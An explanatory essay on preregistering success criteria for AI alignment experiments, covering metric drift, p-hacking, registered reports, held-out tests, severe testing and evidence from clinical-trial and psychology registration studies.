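# Preregistering success criteria for AI alignment experiments

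## Preregistration, registered reports and metric drift

Preregistration means making a dated record of a study's hypotheses, measures and planned analysis before the data exist. Public registries have held such records for clinical trials since around 2000. Psychologists took up the practice later, after many well-known findings failed to replicate, and some researchers now use it for experiments on AI systems. Without preregistration, a researcher can pick the measure of success after seeing the results and usually find one that came out well, and readers of the finished paper have no way to tell.

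Researchers in AI alignment try to make AI systems behave as people intend. An alignment experiment applies a method to an AI system, or to people working with one, and measures whether the method makes the system behave more as intended or helps people understand its behaviour better. Interpretability researchers try to explain what a model does from the numbers inside it, using tools such as sparse autoencoders, which split those numbers into more readable parts. Unlearning researchers try to remove particular knowledge from a trained model and leave the rest intact. Oversight researchers look for ways that people, or weaker models, can check the work of a model that may know more than they do.

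Suppose a team treats a language model so that it forgets a body of dangerous chemistry, then asks it 500 four-option questions on the subject. The untreated model is the baseline, the simpler method or untreated system with which researchers compare a result. Accuracy on the 500 questions is the primary metric, the one measure that decides whether the experiment succeeded. Guessing yields 25 per cent, so the team sets a success threshold of 30 per cent and will count the hypothesis that the treatment works as supported only if accuracy is at or below that value. The team also adopts a kill criterion, a condition set beforehand under which it will stop the work or withdraw the claim. In this case, the condition is a loss of more than five points on a test of general knowledge. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), a study of changing a model's behaviour by altering its internal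 activations, every paid experiment had a dated plan with continue-or-stop rules, and two of those rules led to verdicts that the researchers would have preferred to avoid.

Even so, the team still has many choices. It could count refusals as wrong answers or exclude them, show the answer options or hide them, or evaluate an earlier version of the treated model. Methodologists use the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for defensible choices like these, which a researcher can make differently after seeing the results. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, lists many more for AI work, including even the rule for retrying a failed request, and points out that running another configuration takes only seconds and costs pennies.

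Whether such freedom does harm depends on the study's purpose. Flexibility is useful in exploratory work, where researchers look for hypotheses. In confirmatory work, they test a hypothesis they fixed in advance. The psychologist Daniël Lakens writes in *Preregistration and Transparency* that when exploring data, "you can perform a hypothesis test, but you cannot test a hypothesis".

### Metric drift and its neighbours

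Metric drift occurs when a researcher, after seeing results, changes the measure or threshold that decides whether an experiment succeeded and does not disclose the change. Changing the metric before any results exist is a design improvement. If a team changes it afterwards and tells readers, the change is a disclosed deviation from the registered plan.

Honest researchers can also drift between metrics. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes a comparison of two training methods, COMBO and GSPO. COMBO won on validation accuracy at a matched training step, while GSPO won by about 67 per cent on the highest reward reached within the full budget. COMBO's lead also depended on stopping the comparison at step 40 of 100. Supporters of either method could write a truthful paper claiming that it won. The guide calls choosing the metric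 afterwards "a reward hack you run on yourself", where a reward hack is a way of getting the score without doing the task.

The best-known older term for a problem similar to metric drift is p-hacking, which means searching through analyses for a statistically significant result. A result is significant when its p-value, the probability of data at least this extreme if no effect exists, falls below a set level, usually 5 per cent. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) recall in *False-Positive Citations* that psychologists used to think dropping an inconvenient measure was wrong in the way jaywalking is wrong, until simulations convinced the three of them that it was more like robbing a bank. Metric drift and p-hacking overlap, but each can occur without the other. Removing outliers until the p-value drops is p-hacking, though the metric stays the same. A researcher who swaps one interpretability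 score for another may never compute a p-value, and many machine-learning papers contain none.

HARKing (hypothesising after the results are known) means presenting a hypothesis formed after seeing the results as if it came first. In *Big little lies*, Stefan and Schönbrodt (2023) distinguish HARKing, which changes the hypothesis to fit the data, from p-hacking, which keeps the hypothesis and changes the analysis. By that distinction, metric drift belongs with p-hacking, because the claim "our method removes the knowledge" stays the same while the evidence for it changes. Stefan and Schönbrodt concede that the boundary blurs when the measures differ a lot in meaning. The same is true of drift, since a team that starts by measuring forgetting and ends by measuring how politely the model refuses has in effect adopted a new hypothesis.

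Metric drift most closely resembles undisclosed outcome switching. Prieto, Ucci and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, use "outcome switching" for any mismatch between the outcomes a trial specified in advance and those in its publication: a primary outcome dropped or demoted to secondary, a secondary outcome promoted to primary, a new outcome added, or a changed time of measurement. An undisclosed switch made after seeing the results is metric drift in a registered trial. But outcome switching presupposes a registration to compare the paper against. Most alignment experiments have none, so drift in them leaves no record. Metric drift also includes changing the threshold for success while keeping the same measure.

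A measure can keep the same name while its definition changes. Prieto and colleagues cite a reanalysis of one randomised trial under eight definitions of "bleeding". The odds ratio, where 1 means no difference between the groups, ranged from 0.23 to 0.94, and the p-value from below 0.001 to 0.89. The reanalysis did not establish that the original trialists had reported selectively, but it does show how much a result can depend on how one word is defined. The words "forgotten", "faithful" and "safe" are no more precise than "bleeding".

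Goodhart's law describes a different failure, in which a measure stops tracking its target once people optimise for it. If the unlearning team trains its model against the 500 questions until the model fails them all, and the model can still answer a rephrased question correctly, the metric hasn't changed but it no longer measures whether the model has lost the knowledge. Preregistration offers little protection against this, because a registered metric can fail in the same way, and announcing it early may even give people longer to optimise for it.

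### The arithmetic of many metrics

A little probability shows how much drift can distort a result. Let the treatment have no effect whatever, and let each metric carry a 5 per cent chance of indicating success by luck. A single metric then correctly indicates failure with probability 0.95. If the metrics are independent, all *k* of them indicate failure with probability 0.95^*k*, so the chance that at least one indicates success is

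1 − 0.95^*k*.

| Independent metrics tried | Chance of at least one false success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |

If each metric has a 5 per cent chance of showing a false success, a worthless method is more likely than not to succeed on at least one of fourteen independent metrics. The probability is the same if a researcher tries them one at a time and stops at the first that works, and that researcher may sincerely remember having tried only a few. Five per cent is an optimistic assumption, because many papers in the field run no significance test and nobody knows the error rate per metric. At 10 per cent each, ten independent metrics give a 65 per cent chance of at least one false success.

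Real metrics are seldom independent. Two scores computed from the same model outputs share much of their random variation, and if one is a perfect copy of the other, the pair gives no more chances of a false positive than a single metric. Positive correlation therefore lowers the overall false-positive rate towards 5 per cent. Ulrich and Miller (2020), in *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability*, calculate a rate of 34 per cent for ten measures that correlate at 0.2, using one-tailed tests. Stefan and Schönbrodt simulated three, five and ten measures at correlations of 0, 0.3 and 0.8. They found a rate of roughly 40 per cent for ten uncorrelated measures, in line with the formula, and lower rates as the correlation rose or the number of measures fell. Increasing the sample from 30 to 300 per group did not reduce the rates.

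Correlation between metrics is probably less reassuring than it sounds. A researcher whose first metric has failed gains nothing from a second that nearly always agrees with it, so the useful alternatives are those that can disagree. Metrics computed from identical data can differ widely. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) had a language model rank ten candidates in each of 100 requests, then sent byte-identical requests at least a day later. The full ranking was unchanged in 78 cases, the top candidate was the same in 95, and 98.6 per cent of the 4,500 pairs of candidates kept their order. Zhu and Zhang had set a threshold of 99 per cent for the full ranking, so the result clearly failed, but either of the other figures would have supported a paper claiming that the instrument was nearly stable.

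Lakens cites a 1966 example from the psychologist David Bakan, in which a researcher gets a two-sided p-value of 0.08, then decides that a one-sided test was appropriate and reports 0.04. Anyone who follows that policy has an error rate of 10 per cent, twice the stated 5 per cent. In the extreme case, a researcher who sets the threshold at whatever score the experiment produced will always succeed.

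The two standard repairs are to name one primary metric in advance, which brings *k* back to 1, or to keep several and tighten the standard for each. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, so each of ten metrics is tested at 0.5 per cent and the chance of any false success stays just under 5 per cent. Lakens applies it to a 2011 paper in which Daryl Bem claimed that people could sense the future position of erotic pictures, with a p-value of 0.013. Bem had tested five kinds of picture, so the corrected threshold was 0.01, and his result misses it. The correction works only if every test is counted, so *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends defining in advance which tests belong to the family that shares the error rate.

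Researchers can still look at many metrics. Ulrich and Miller point out that doing so also raises the chance of detecting a real effect, which is a good reason to do it in exploratory work. The error is reporting the best result as though no other metrics had been tested.

### Three ways of committing in advance

Bakan wondered whether a researcher should register the choice of test in some central registry, or mail himself a letter so that the postmark would prove the date. Online registries now record the date. **Preregistration** in this form fixes only what the plan specifies, so a plan that promises to "measure unlearning" constrains almost nothing. According to Mellor, Corker and Whaley in *Preregistration templates as a new addition to the evidence-based toxicology toolbox*, registering the outcomes works against selective non-reporting, and registering the analysis works against p-hacking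 and HARKing.

Even a precise preregistered plan leaves several problems unsolved. The registered metric may be a poor one, since no reviewer has to read the plan. Researchers can depart from the plan and hope that nobody compares it with the paper, or they can leave a disappointing study unpublished. AI experiments add another loophole, because a team can run an entire experiment in an afternoon and then register the version that worked. Vaccaro's template for such studies asks researchers to attest that data collection has not begun and to disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. She grants that researchers can still lie, though the record makes lying riskier.

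A **registered report** adds peer review before the results are known. At stage one, reviewers read the question, hypotheses, methods and planned analysis, and the journal provisionally accepts the paper. The researchers then run the experiment. At stage two, reviewers check that the researchers followed the plan, and the journal publishes the paper whatever the outcome. Odd Erik Gundersen, a computer scientist at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, describes a variant in which the journal publishes the plan as its own paper and guarantees to publish a second paper with the results. In both versions, specialists can object to a weak metric while the researchers can still replace it, and negative results get published. However, the extra review causes delay, and reviewers can still approve a bad metric. Gundersen adds that the format is no use for work that does not yet have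 a hypothesis to test.

Machine learning researchers have their own safeguard, the **held-out test**, which uses data, tasks or models that they keep unused until the final evaluation. A model can memorise its training examples, and a team that tunes its method against a set of questions will fit that set's quirks, so only fresh material gives a fair measurement. This protects against overfitting, which a registered plan does not address.

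But a held-out test fixes the data and leaves the choice of metric open. The unlearning team could leave its 500 questions unused until the last day and then compute, from the same answers, the accuracy, the probability that the model gave to the right option, the share of refusals and the drop relative to any of several baselines. It could then report whichever result looked best, even though the test set had been properly held out. Vaccaro observes that behavioural studies of AI agents have no test set to hold out, because the experiment is itself the evaluation and the researchers write the prompts for it.

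*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes using a future model as the held-out test. The researcher registers the prompts, the outcome formula and a rule for selecting the confirmatory model before that model exists, then waits for its release, so nobody can have already tried the analysis on it. The proposal relies on the observation that p-hacked results often fail to carry over from one model to the next. The method suits claims about language models in general better than claims about one system. In most alignment experiments, a preregistered plan and a held-out test complement each other, and a careful team would use both.

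### Three test cases

A change that readers know about is, by definition, never metric drift, but the changed test may still be worse than the planned one. Lakens argues that a deviation may trade the severity of a test, meaning how likely it was to expose a false prediction, against the validity of the conclusion. He asks researchers to state when, where and why they deviated and how the change affected both. In his view, a test with a disclosed deviation from its plan is usually still more severe than one that had no plan. Three invented cases illustrate how disclosed changes can affect a test.

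**A bug in the metric.** The unlearning team measures 41 per cent accuracy, well above its threshold of 30. A team member then finds that the scoring script marks an answer correct whenever the right letter appears anywhere in the reply, so "it could be A, B, C or D" earns a point. After the bug is fixed, accuracy is 28 per cent. If the team defined accuracy in its plan as the share of questions on which the model selects only the right option, the fix restores the registered measure and is not drift, though failing to report it would be an undisclosed deviation. If the team wrote only "accuracy" in its plan, deciding now how to score hedged replies means choosing a metric, and doing so without disclosing it is drift.

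Disclosure matters in both versions, because teams look harder for bugs when a result disappoints them. The team might not have opened the script if the first figure had been 28. Publishing both scores and applying the same repair to the baseline would partly address that doubt. *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (2026) reports a similar problem in a real study. The researchers corrected a denominator from 1,224 to 2,448 after evaluating their models but before reaching a verdict, and left the evaluation code and the sixty result records unchanged. They had planned to keep the outcomes sealed until all sixty runs finished, but their software evaluated each run as it completed, so they had seen outcomes before they made the correction. They disclose this and concede that the intended protection failed. Readers can check the correction and may well accept it, but they cannot treat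 it as blind.

Metric drift can occur when a team presents a secondary measure as its main result. For example, an oversight team might give code reviewers an AI assistant and register the share of planted errors they find as the primary metric, with time taken as a secondary one. The assistant makes no difference to the errors found, but reviewers finish 30 per cent sooner. The team then calls the assistant a success for oversight because of the time saved, without mentioning which measure was primary. In clinical trials, this would be described as downgrading a primary outcome and upgrading a secondary one. The team could have avoided drift by reporting both measures in their registered order and saying that the main hypothesis was not supported, but reviewers worked faster. If the plan accounted for the extra test in its error rate, the speed result stands as a planned secondary finding.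 Otherwise, it is exploratory and needs a new experiment.

Suppose an interpretability team tests a tool that writes descriptions of a model's internal features. It registers a threshold of 95 per cent agreement between the tool's labels and those of a human expert, and the tool scores 82. The team then discovers that two experts agree with each other only 85 per cent of the time, lowers the threshold to 80 and announces success. This is metric drift if the team doesn't disclose the change. If it does, the reason for lowering the threshold looks sound, since no tool should have to match an expert more closely than a second expert does. But the team chose 80 when it already knew the score was 82. The tool failed the registered test, the original threshold was a mistake, and the new one can only confirm anything on labels that nobody has yet collected.

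Zhu and Zhang faced this situation with their 99 per cent requirement. In their follow-up tests, agreement between identical requests was only about 80 per cent even within a single day, so no instrument of that kind could have passed. They kept the threshold and the metric and published the failure. They also disclosed that they had frozen part of that campaign's plan only after seeing two development results. They estimate that a pilot with about 2 per cent of the study's requests would have revealed the problem before they committed to the threshold.

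## Why a test fixed in advance counts for more

Had Zhu and Zhang lowered their threshold and announced a pass, the pass would have been worth very little. The argument for that judgement has four premises:

1. A result supports a claim well only if the test would probably have failed had the claim been false.
2. A researcher who chooses the metric after seeing the results makes failure unlikely, even if the claim is false.
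3. Readers of the finished paper cannot see which choices the researcher had.
4. A dated plan shows readers what the researcher settled beforehand, so they can judge how hard the test was to pass.

The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo developed the account of severe testing behind the first premise. For significance tests, Mayo (2026), in *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale*, measures severity as the probability that the method would have produced a smaller effect than the one observed if no real effect existed. In a properly designed test, this is one minus the p-value, so a p-value of 0.01 corresponds to a severity of 0.99.

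The same result can test one claim severely and another hardly at all. The unlearning team's treated model passes if it answers no more than 30 per cent of 500 questions correctly. A model with a long-run accuracy of 40 per cent would pass by luck only a few times in a million, so a pass is strong evidence that accuracy has fallen below 40 per cent. But a model with a long-run accuracy of 31 per cent would pass about one time in three, so a pass does little to rule that out.

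Lakens (2019) bases the case for preregistration on Mayo's requirement. People are more impressed by a dart thrower who says they will hit the bullseye, and does, than by one who says they will hit the board, because the first prediction could have failed in more ways. He concludes that a plan should state which results would count against the prediction, as well as which analysis the researchers will run.

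Choosing what counts as success after seeing the results removes the risk of failing the test. Lakens quotes Charles Babbage, who in 1830 called the practice "cooking" and wrote that a cook with a hundred observations would be very unlucky not to find fifteen or twenty fit to serve. Deciding when to stop collecting data based on the results has the same effect, because a researcher who keeps adding data and retesting until the result is significant can push the false-positive rate towards 100 per cent.

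Lakens also invents a case in which a reviewer's verdict changes as the reviewer learns more. Researchers register a test for a straight-line relationship, find none, and report a curved one instead. The reviewer has unpublished data with the same curve and so considers the curve well tested. The reviewer then obtains the raw data and discovers that the researchers broke their stopping rule. The file also contains eight ways of calculating the outcome, only one of which gives a significant curve, and the plan had not specified the calculation carefully. The reviewer now thinks the curve was barely tested. Lakens considers both verdicts reasonable, given what the reviewer knew at the time.

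### How many successes are real

Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. Their tests have 80 per cent power, which is the chance of detecting an effect that exists, and a 5 per cent false-positive rate. They would get 80 real successes and 45 false ones, so 64 per cent of their successes would be real. If they could choose freely among ten independent metrics, the false-positive rate would rise to 40 per cent. Free choice also makes true hypotheses more likely to succeed, so the last column assumes the best case, in which all of them do.

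| | Metric fixed | Free choice, power unchanged | Free choice, power 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| True hypotheses that succeed (of 100) | 80 | 80 | 100 |
| False hypotheses that succeed (of 900) | 45 | 360 | 360 |
| Share of successes that are real | 64% | 18% | 22% |

A success multiplies the odds that a hypothesis is true by the power divided by the false-positive rate. With a fixed metric, that factor is 0.8/0.05, or 16, which raises starting odds of 1 to 9 to 16 to 9. With free choice, the factor is at most 1/0.4, or 2.5, so the same starting odds rise to at most 2.5 to 9.

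Both inputs are assumptions. If half of all tested hypotheses were true, 94 per cent of successes would be real with a fixed metric and at most 71 per cent with a freely chosen one. Drift therefore does the most harm in fields where most ideas are wrong. The 40 per cent error rate comes from assuming that every researcher tries ten unrelated metrics and reports the best.

Choi's *Preregistration and Predictivism* describes a similar calculation that Scheel and colleagues ran in reverse. Registered reports in psychology support their hypotheses less often than ordinary papers do. If flexible analysis and selective publication explained none of that gap, ordinary papers would have to test true hypotheses more than 90 per cent of the time, with statistical power above 90 per cent. Other research contradicts both figures.

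### Prediction and accommodation

Some philosophers deny that it matters when a hypothesis was written down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute to the nineteenth century. A theory accommodates evidence if its inventor used that evidence to build it, and predicts the evidence otherwise. William Whewell thought successful predictions carried special weight. John Stuart Mill replied that they served to "impress the ignorant vulgar". John Maynard Keynes later called the virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He argued that people who propose a hypothesis in advance usually have some other ground for it, and that this ground gives the hypothesis its extra support.

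Choi illustrates the objection with a puzzle from the philosopher Alan Musgrave. One scientist builds a theory from two data sets, and another reaches the identical theory from the first set alone. If data can't support a theory they were used to build, the second data set supports the theory for the second scientist but not for the first.

Mayo agrees that a hypothesis built from data can pass a severe test on those same data. She once worked out what kind of car had dented her 1976 Camaro by looking for a tail fin that matched the dent. Investigators who search a DNA database also choose a suspect by the match, and the match is good evidence if false matches are very rare. In such cases the investigator selects a hypothesis because it fits, but a false one would almost certainly not have fitted. A team that picks the best of ten metrics cannot claim this, because at least one of the ten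 would often have indicated success even if the treatment did nothing.

Timing can still be a useful clue. In a thought experiment by Patrick Maher, one person watches 99 coin flips with no apparent pattern, recites them, and predicts that the next will be heads. Another calls all 99 correctly in advance and makes the same prediction. Most people trust the second forecaster more, since 99 correct calls suggest a reliable method. In Marc Lange's version, the flips strictly alternate, and the difference between the forecasters almost disappears because anyone can see the pattern. In Choi's version, a paper reports 20 flips that alternate perfectly, but the preregistered plan was for 35. A reader who sees the plan can suspect that the researcher produced the pattern by leaving out 15 flips, in which case the reported flips are poor evidence of a real pattern.

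Statisticians who accept the likelihood principle make a more technical version of the objection. They hold that data bear on a hypothesis only through how probable each rival hypothesis makes the data, so a researcher's intention to stop early or to test something else is irrelevant once the data are in. Mayo answers that such intentions leave the statistician's assessment unchanged but raise the probability of reaching it in error.

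The two camps are closer on metric drift than this suggests. A follower of the likelihood principle who sees all ten scores can weigh them all and has little need of a plan. But a follower who sees only one score, chosen because it was good, learns only that the best of an unknown number of scores was good. The probability of that under each hypothesis depends on how many scores there were, so this reader also needs to know how the team chose the one it reported.

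### Weak theories

In *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, Szollosi and colleagues reject the arguments that preregistration solves statistical problems, such as error rates across many tests, and that it nudges researchers to think harder. They hold that a weak link between the statistical model and the theory behind it limits how informative a test can be, and that better statistics do little to help. They also see little reason to expect that registering a plan will produce better theories.

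The objection applies to unlearning. If the treatment has only taught the model to pick wrong letters on multiple-choice questions, meeting the preregistered criterion is a severe test of the claim that accuracy fell, but it doesn't test whether the knowledge is gone.

In *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* (2021), Devezer, Navarro and colleagues give a statistical example of a similar failure. They simulated data with a true slope of 20 and errors in the measurements. With 100 data points, an analysis that ignored the measurement error gave a 95 per cent confidence interval of 7.94 to 12.37, while the correct model gave 19.86 to 20.21. Under some settings the false result was almost perfectly reproducible, so a team that preregistered the faulty analysis and followed it exactly would have kept getting the wrong answer. They also complain that reformers often go straight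 from an informal worry to a policy, without proving that the policy works or saying under what assumptions.

All this is a sound objection to treating registration as a certificate of quality, but a poor reason to leave the metric open. *Preregistration and Transparency* concedes that a plan would add nothing if a theory were so well specified that it permitted only one rational analysis, but in most fields theories leave much more room than that. Choi borrows an example from Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken, in which a researcher expects Democrats and Republicans to differ on a mathematics test set in a healthcare or a military context. The researcher could justify analysing only men, who tend to be more ideological, or only women, who may be more sensitive to context. When a theory is weak, researchers can find a respectable reason for whichever analysis happened to work. Preregistration doesn't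 strengthen the theory, but it stops researchers from exploiting the weakness unnoticed. For that reason, *Why preregistration is not redundant* (2019), a reply to Szollosi and colleagues, defends it as harm reduction.

### Reporting every reasonable analysis

A registered analysis may still be one of several equally reasonable ones. The unlearning team had to decide how to count refusals, whether to show the answer options and which version of the model to evaluate. Two possibilities for each decision make eight analyses, so a plan that specifies only one leaves seven unreported. A multiverse analysis runs all the reasonable combinations and reports every result. If accuracy is below the threshold in all eight, the finding doesn't depend on those choices, and if it is below in only two, readers can see which choices the finding depends on. The reanalysis of one trial under eight definitions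 of "bleeding" was in effect a small multiverse analysis.

A multiverse analysis has advantages over a single registered analysis. It works on data that already exist, and it suits AI experiments because running one more configuration is easy, which makes a multiverse practical even though it also makes drift easy.

But someone has to decide which analyses are reasonable and what pattern of results counts as success. A team that decides this after seeing the results can drop combinations that failed or add near-copies of ones that passed. Counting passes also gives a bad analysis the same weight as a good one. The method doesn't suit metrics that measure different things, either. For example, the average of a score for forgetting and a score for polite refusal doesn't measure either one.

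A team can avoid most of this by registering the whole multiverse of analyses in advance. It might set a threshold of 30 per cent accuracy for one main analysis and require 35 per cent or less in at least six of the other seven. The numbers would still be somewhat arbitrary, but the team could not have fitted them to the result.

### What is true and what a reader can check

Lakens observes that a researcher with a perfect memory who wants only to avoid bias could just make a mental note of the planned analysis. The point of writing it down is to convince other people. A good test is one that a false claim would probably fail, and leaving a team free to choose its metric weakens the test even if nobody reads the paper. A team that privately keeps to its metric has therefore run as severe a test as a team that registers the same metric. Registration doesn't affect whether the claim is true,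 but readers need a dated record because they can't otherwise tell whether the team kept to its metric.

Choi finds Lakens's argument incomplete because Lakens explains how a plan helps other people evaluate a test but not why their evaluation matters for knowledge. Choi suggests an answer from the philosopher Helen Longino, who holds that an observation becomes scientific only when the person who made it is open to challenge and correction by others.

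The psychologist Mark Rubin doubts that readers need the plan. In *Does Preregistration Improve the Interpretablity and Credibility of Research Findings?* (2020), he asks what a record of past intentions adds when researchers give clear reasons for their present analysis and let anyone inspect their materials. Open data would have exposed the eight calculations in Lakens's example, but it would not expose a metric that a team computed and deleted, or a model that it evaluated and left out of the paper.

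Karl Popper, who held that a scientific theory must risk refutation, measured a test's severity as the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis and background knowledge, divided by its probability given the background knowledge alone. Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy*, points out that this ratio does not include a private search through ten metrics, so on Popper's account a preregistered plan adds nothing. Mayo, whom Rubin quotes, objects that this leaves readers to catch cherry-picking by intuition. Her objection seems especially apt for new alignment metrics, because readers rarely have the background knowledge to judge how surprising a given score should be.

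Rubin also argues that a plan fails even on Mayo's account if researchers may depart from it. For example, a team might switch to a different significance test because its data violate an assumption of the registered one. Other samples would have prompted other changes, so the full procedure includes an unknown number of possible tests, and its error rate can't be calculated. Averaging across five fields, Rubin puts the share of preregistered studies with at least one deviation at about three-quarters.

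When researchers depart from a preregistered plan, the exact error rate is lost, but the plan still helps the reader. *Preregistration and Transparency* gives the example of a plan that overlooked participants too drunk to respond meaningfully, where most researchers would regard excluding them as making the test more severe. A reader who knows about that one change and the reason for it can judge the result far better than one who doesn't know whether the team tried one analysis or forty.

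The earlier arithmetic gives an idea of how much it helps readers to know which teams fixed their metric in advance. Suppose half of all teams do so and half choose freely among ten metrics, with each half testing 1,000 hypotheses. Even if free choice catches every true effect, readers will see 585 successes, of which only 180 (31 per cent) are real. Successes from the teams that fixed their metric are real 64 per cent of the time, but a reader who can't tell the two groups apart has to apply the lower figure to everyone. The reader can apply the higher figure to a team that demonstrably followed a precise plan.

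## What registration changed in medicine and psychology

If fixing a metric in advance prevents false successes, success rates should have fallen once researchers began registering their metrics, and papers should match the registered plans. Medical researchers have the longest record on both predictions. Psychologists started later but have studied both plain preregistration and registered reports.

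### Heart-disease trials before and after 2000

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large randomised trials of drugs or dietary supplements against cardiovascular disease in adults. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) funded all of them, and each cost more than $500,000 a year. The treatment significantly improved the primary outcome in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57 per cent), but in only 2 of the 25 published later (8 per cent). One treatment in each group did significant harm. Investigators had listed their outcomes on ClinicalTrials.gov, the American public registry, before publishing in all of the later trials and none of the earlier ones.

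In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment had a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the registered primary outcome. If the investigators had been free to make one of those measures the primary outcome, nearly half might have reported a success, not far below the earlier 57 per cent. In 7 of the 30 earlier papers, the investigators never said which outcome was primary.

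Other things changed around 2000 as well, and Kaplan and Irvin conclude that their data cannot establish that registration caused the fall. They checked whether the later treatments had been compared with stronger alternatives, and found that investigators used a placebo in 60 per cent of the earlier trials and 64 per cent of the later ones. They doubt that a shortage of promising new drugs explains the fall, because nearly all the treatments had done well enough in earlier studies to win approval. They also doubt that publication bias explains it, because almost all large NHLBI trials are published. But they can't rule out better routine heart care, which leaves a new treatment less room to help, or the NHLBI's closer involvement in the later trials.

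Kaplan and Irvin count a trial as registered if its entry predates publication, but 18 of the 25 later trials began before 2000, so their investigators probably wrote the entries after enrolling patients. In a blinded trial, they might still not have known which treatment was doing better.

The outcomes that investigators measured changed too. Many early investigators measured a bodily marker such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, which is usually easier to improve than survival. On a rough sorting of the outcomes that Kaplan and Irvin list, 16 of the 30 early trials used a marker, compared with 4 of the 25 later ones. But among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events, 7 of 14 were positive before 2000 and 1 of 21 afterwards, so the change in outcomes doesn't explain the fall in positive results.

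Eight per cent is low even for very large trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* reviewed 120 of them, and 33 (28 per cent) significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. Kaplan and Irvin suggest that the NHLBI may fund trials on questions whose answers are uncertain, and this could account for some of the difference. Registration probably explains part of the fall after 2000, but 55 trials are too few to say how much.

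### Outcome switching in leading journals

In 2005 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its member journals would no longer consider unregistered trials for publication. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked whether published trials reported the outcomes specified beforehand. They took all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015 and compared each paper with a protocol dated before the trial began or, if they couldn't find one, with the registry entry. They counted an outcome as correctly reported if the paper disclosed the change, so their figures cover only undisclosed switching.

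Of the 67 trials, 58 (87 per cent) had at least one undisclosed discrepancy between the outcomes specified and those reported. Trialists had specified 97 primary outcomes and reported 76 per cent of them as primary. In 13 trials they left out a primary outcome. They reported just over half of the 818 secondary outcomes and added 365 outcomes without saying that these were new, an average of more than five per trial.

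The 87 per cent figure sounds worse than it is, because it counts a missing secondary outcome the same as a missing primary one, and Goldacre and colleagues did not judge whether any discrepancy changed a trial's conclusion. About a quarter of primary outcomes went missing or changed rank, and that share is the better guide to metric drift. Goldacre and colleagues also cite a 2015 review of 27 similar comparisons, in which the median share of trials with a primary-outcome discrepancy was 31 per cent. In the eight comparisons with data on the direction of the switch, it favoured significant results in half the trials.

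Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter. *The Lancet* printed 16 of 20, after an average of 150 days. The *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine* published theirs online. Only one trial, in the *BMJ*, received a formal correction to its outcomes.

Editors at the *New England Journal* replied that they had no space for every registered outcome, although the reports of its 22 trials included 63 undeclared new ones. They also said that any interested reader could compare the paper with the protocol, which took Goldacre and colleagues one to seven hours per trial. *JAMA* editors thought errors in a registry entry were mainly the responsibility of the people who run the registry.

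*Annals* editors objected that planned outcomes are sometimes poor and that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". This is true, but trialists could have satisfied Goldacre and colleagues by disclosing that they had changed outcomes. The editors' complaint that registry entries are often vague or out of date is stronger. For one trial, two registries and a protocol from the same period listed three different sets of outcomes, so some of the mismatches probably reflect careless record-keeping. The editors may also have treated letters from an organised campaign less kindly than they would have treated an ordinary reader's letter.

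### Two forms of registration in psychology

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. Researchers reported support for their first hypothesis in 96 per cent of the ordinary papers but only 44 per cent of the registered reports.

Much of this gap could exist without any metric drift. Many ordinary studies that fail are never published, whereas failed registered reports are. If 44 per cent of hypotheses succeeded in both kinds of study, and every success but only one in thirty failures from ordinary studies were published, about 96 per cent of the published ordinary results would be positive. Scheel and colleagues suggest that less publication bias in registered reports, fewer false positives or both could explain the difference. Researchers' choice of format may also widen the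 gap. Those who expect a clear success have little reason to accept an extra round of review, whereas those testing a risky idea or repeating a doubtful finding gain a guarantee of publication.

Plain preregistration carries no such guarantee, so it better shows what the plan achieves by itself. *Preregistration in practice* (Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) paired 193 preregistered studies that had earned a prize or a journal badge, excluding registered reports, with unregistered studies on similar topics from the same year. On average, 69 per cent of the results in the preregistered studies were positive, against 68 per cent in the others. Effects were slightly smaller in the preregistered studies, but the difference could be due to chance. The clearest differences were in planning. Researchers who preregistered were more than twice as likely to have calculated the sample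 size they needed (55 against 23 per cent), and their median sample was 216 people rather than 116.

This result is weaker evidence against preregistration than it looks. The 99 per cent confidence interval for the true rate in preregistered studies runs from about 55 to 79 per cent. Also, in preregistered papers, Van den Akker and colleagues looked for the result that matched each registered hypothesis, but in ordinary papers they counted almost every test in the results section. Minor results probably fail more often than main ones, so including them may have lowered the rate for ordinary papers and hidden a real difference between the groups.

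Two other comparisons mixed the two forms of registration. *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research* (Schäfer and Schwarz, 2019) found a median effect of r = 0.16 in preregistered studies, compared with r = 0.36 in studies without preregistration. Van den Akker and colleagues summarise results from Toth and colleagues, who matched preregistered studies with non-preregistered ones from the same papers or journals.

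| Comparison | What counted as registered | Positive results, registered | Positive results, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues | Registered reports only | 44% | 96% |
| Toth and colleagues | Both forms | 48% | 66% |
| Schäfer and Schwarz | Both forms | 64% | 79% |
| Van den Akker and colleagues | Plain preregistration only | 69% | 68% |

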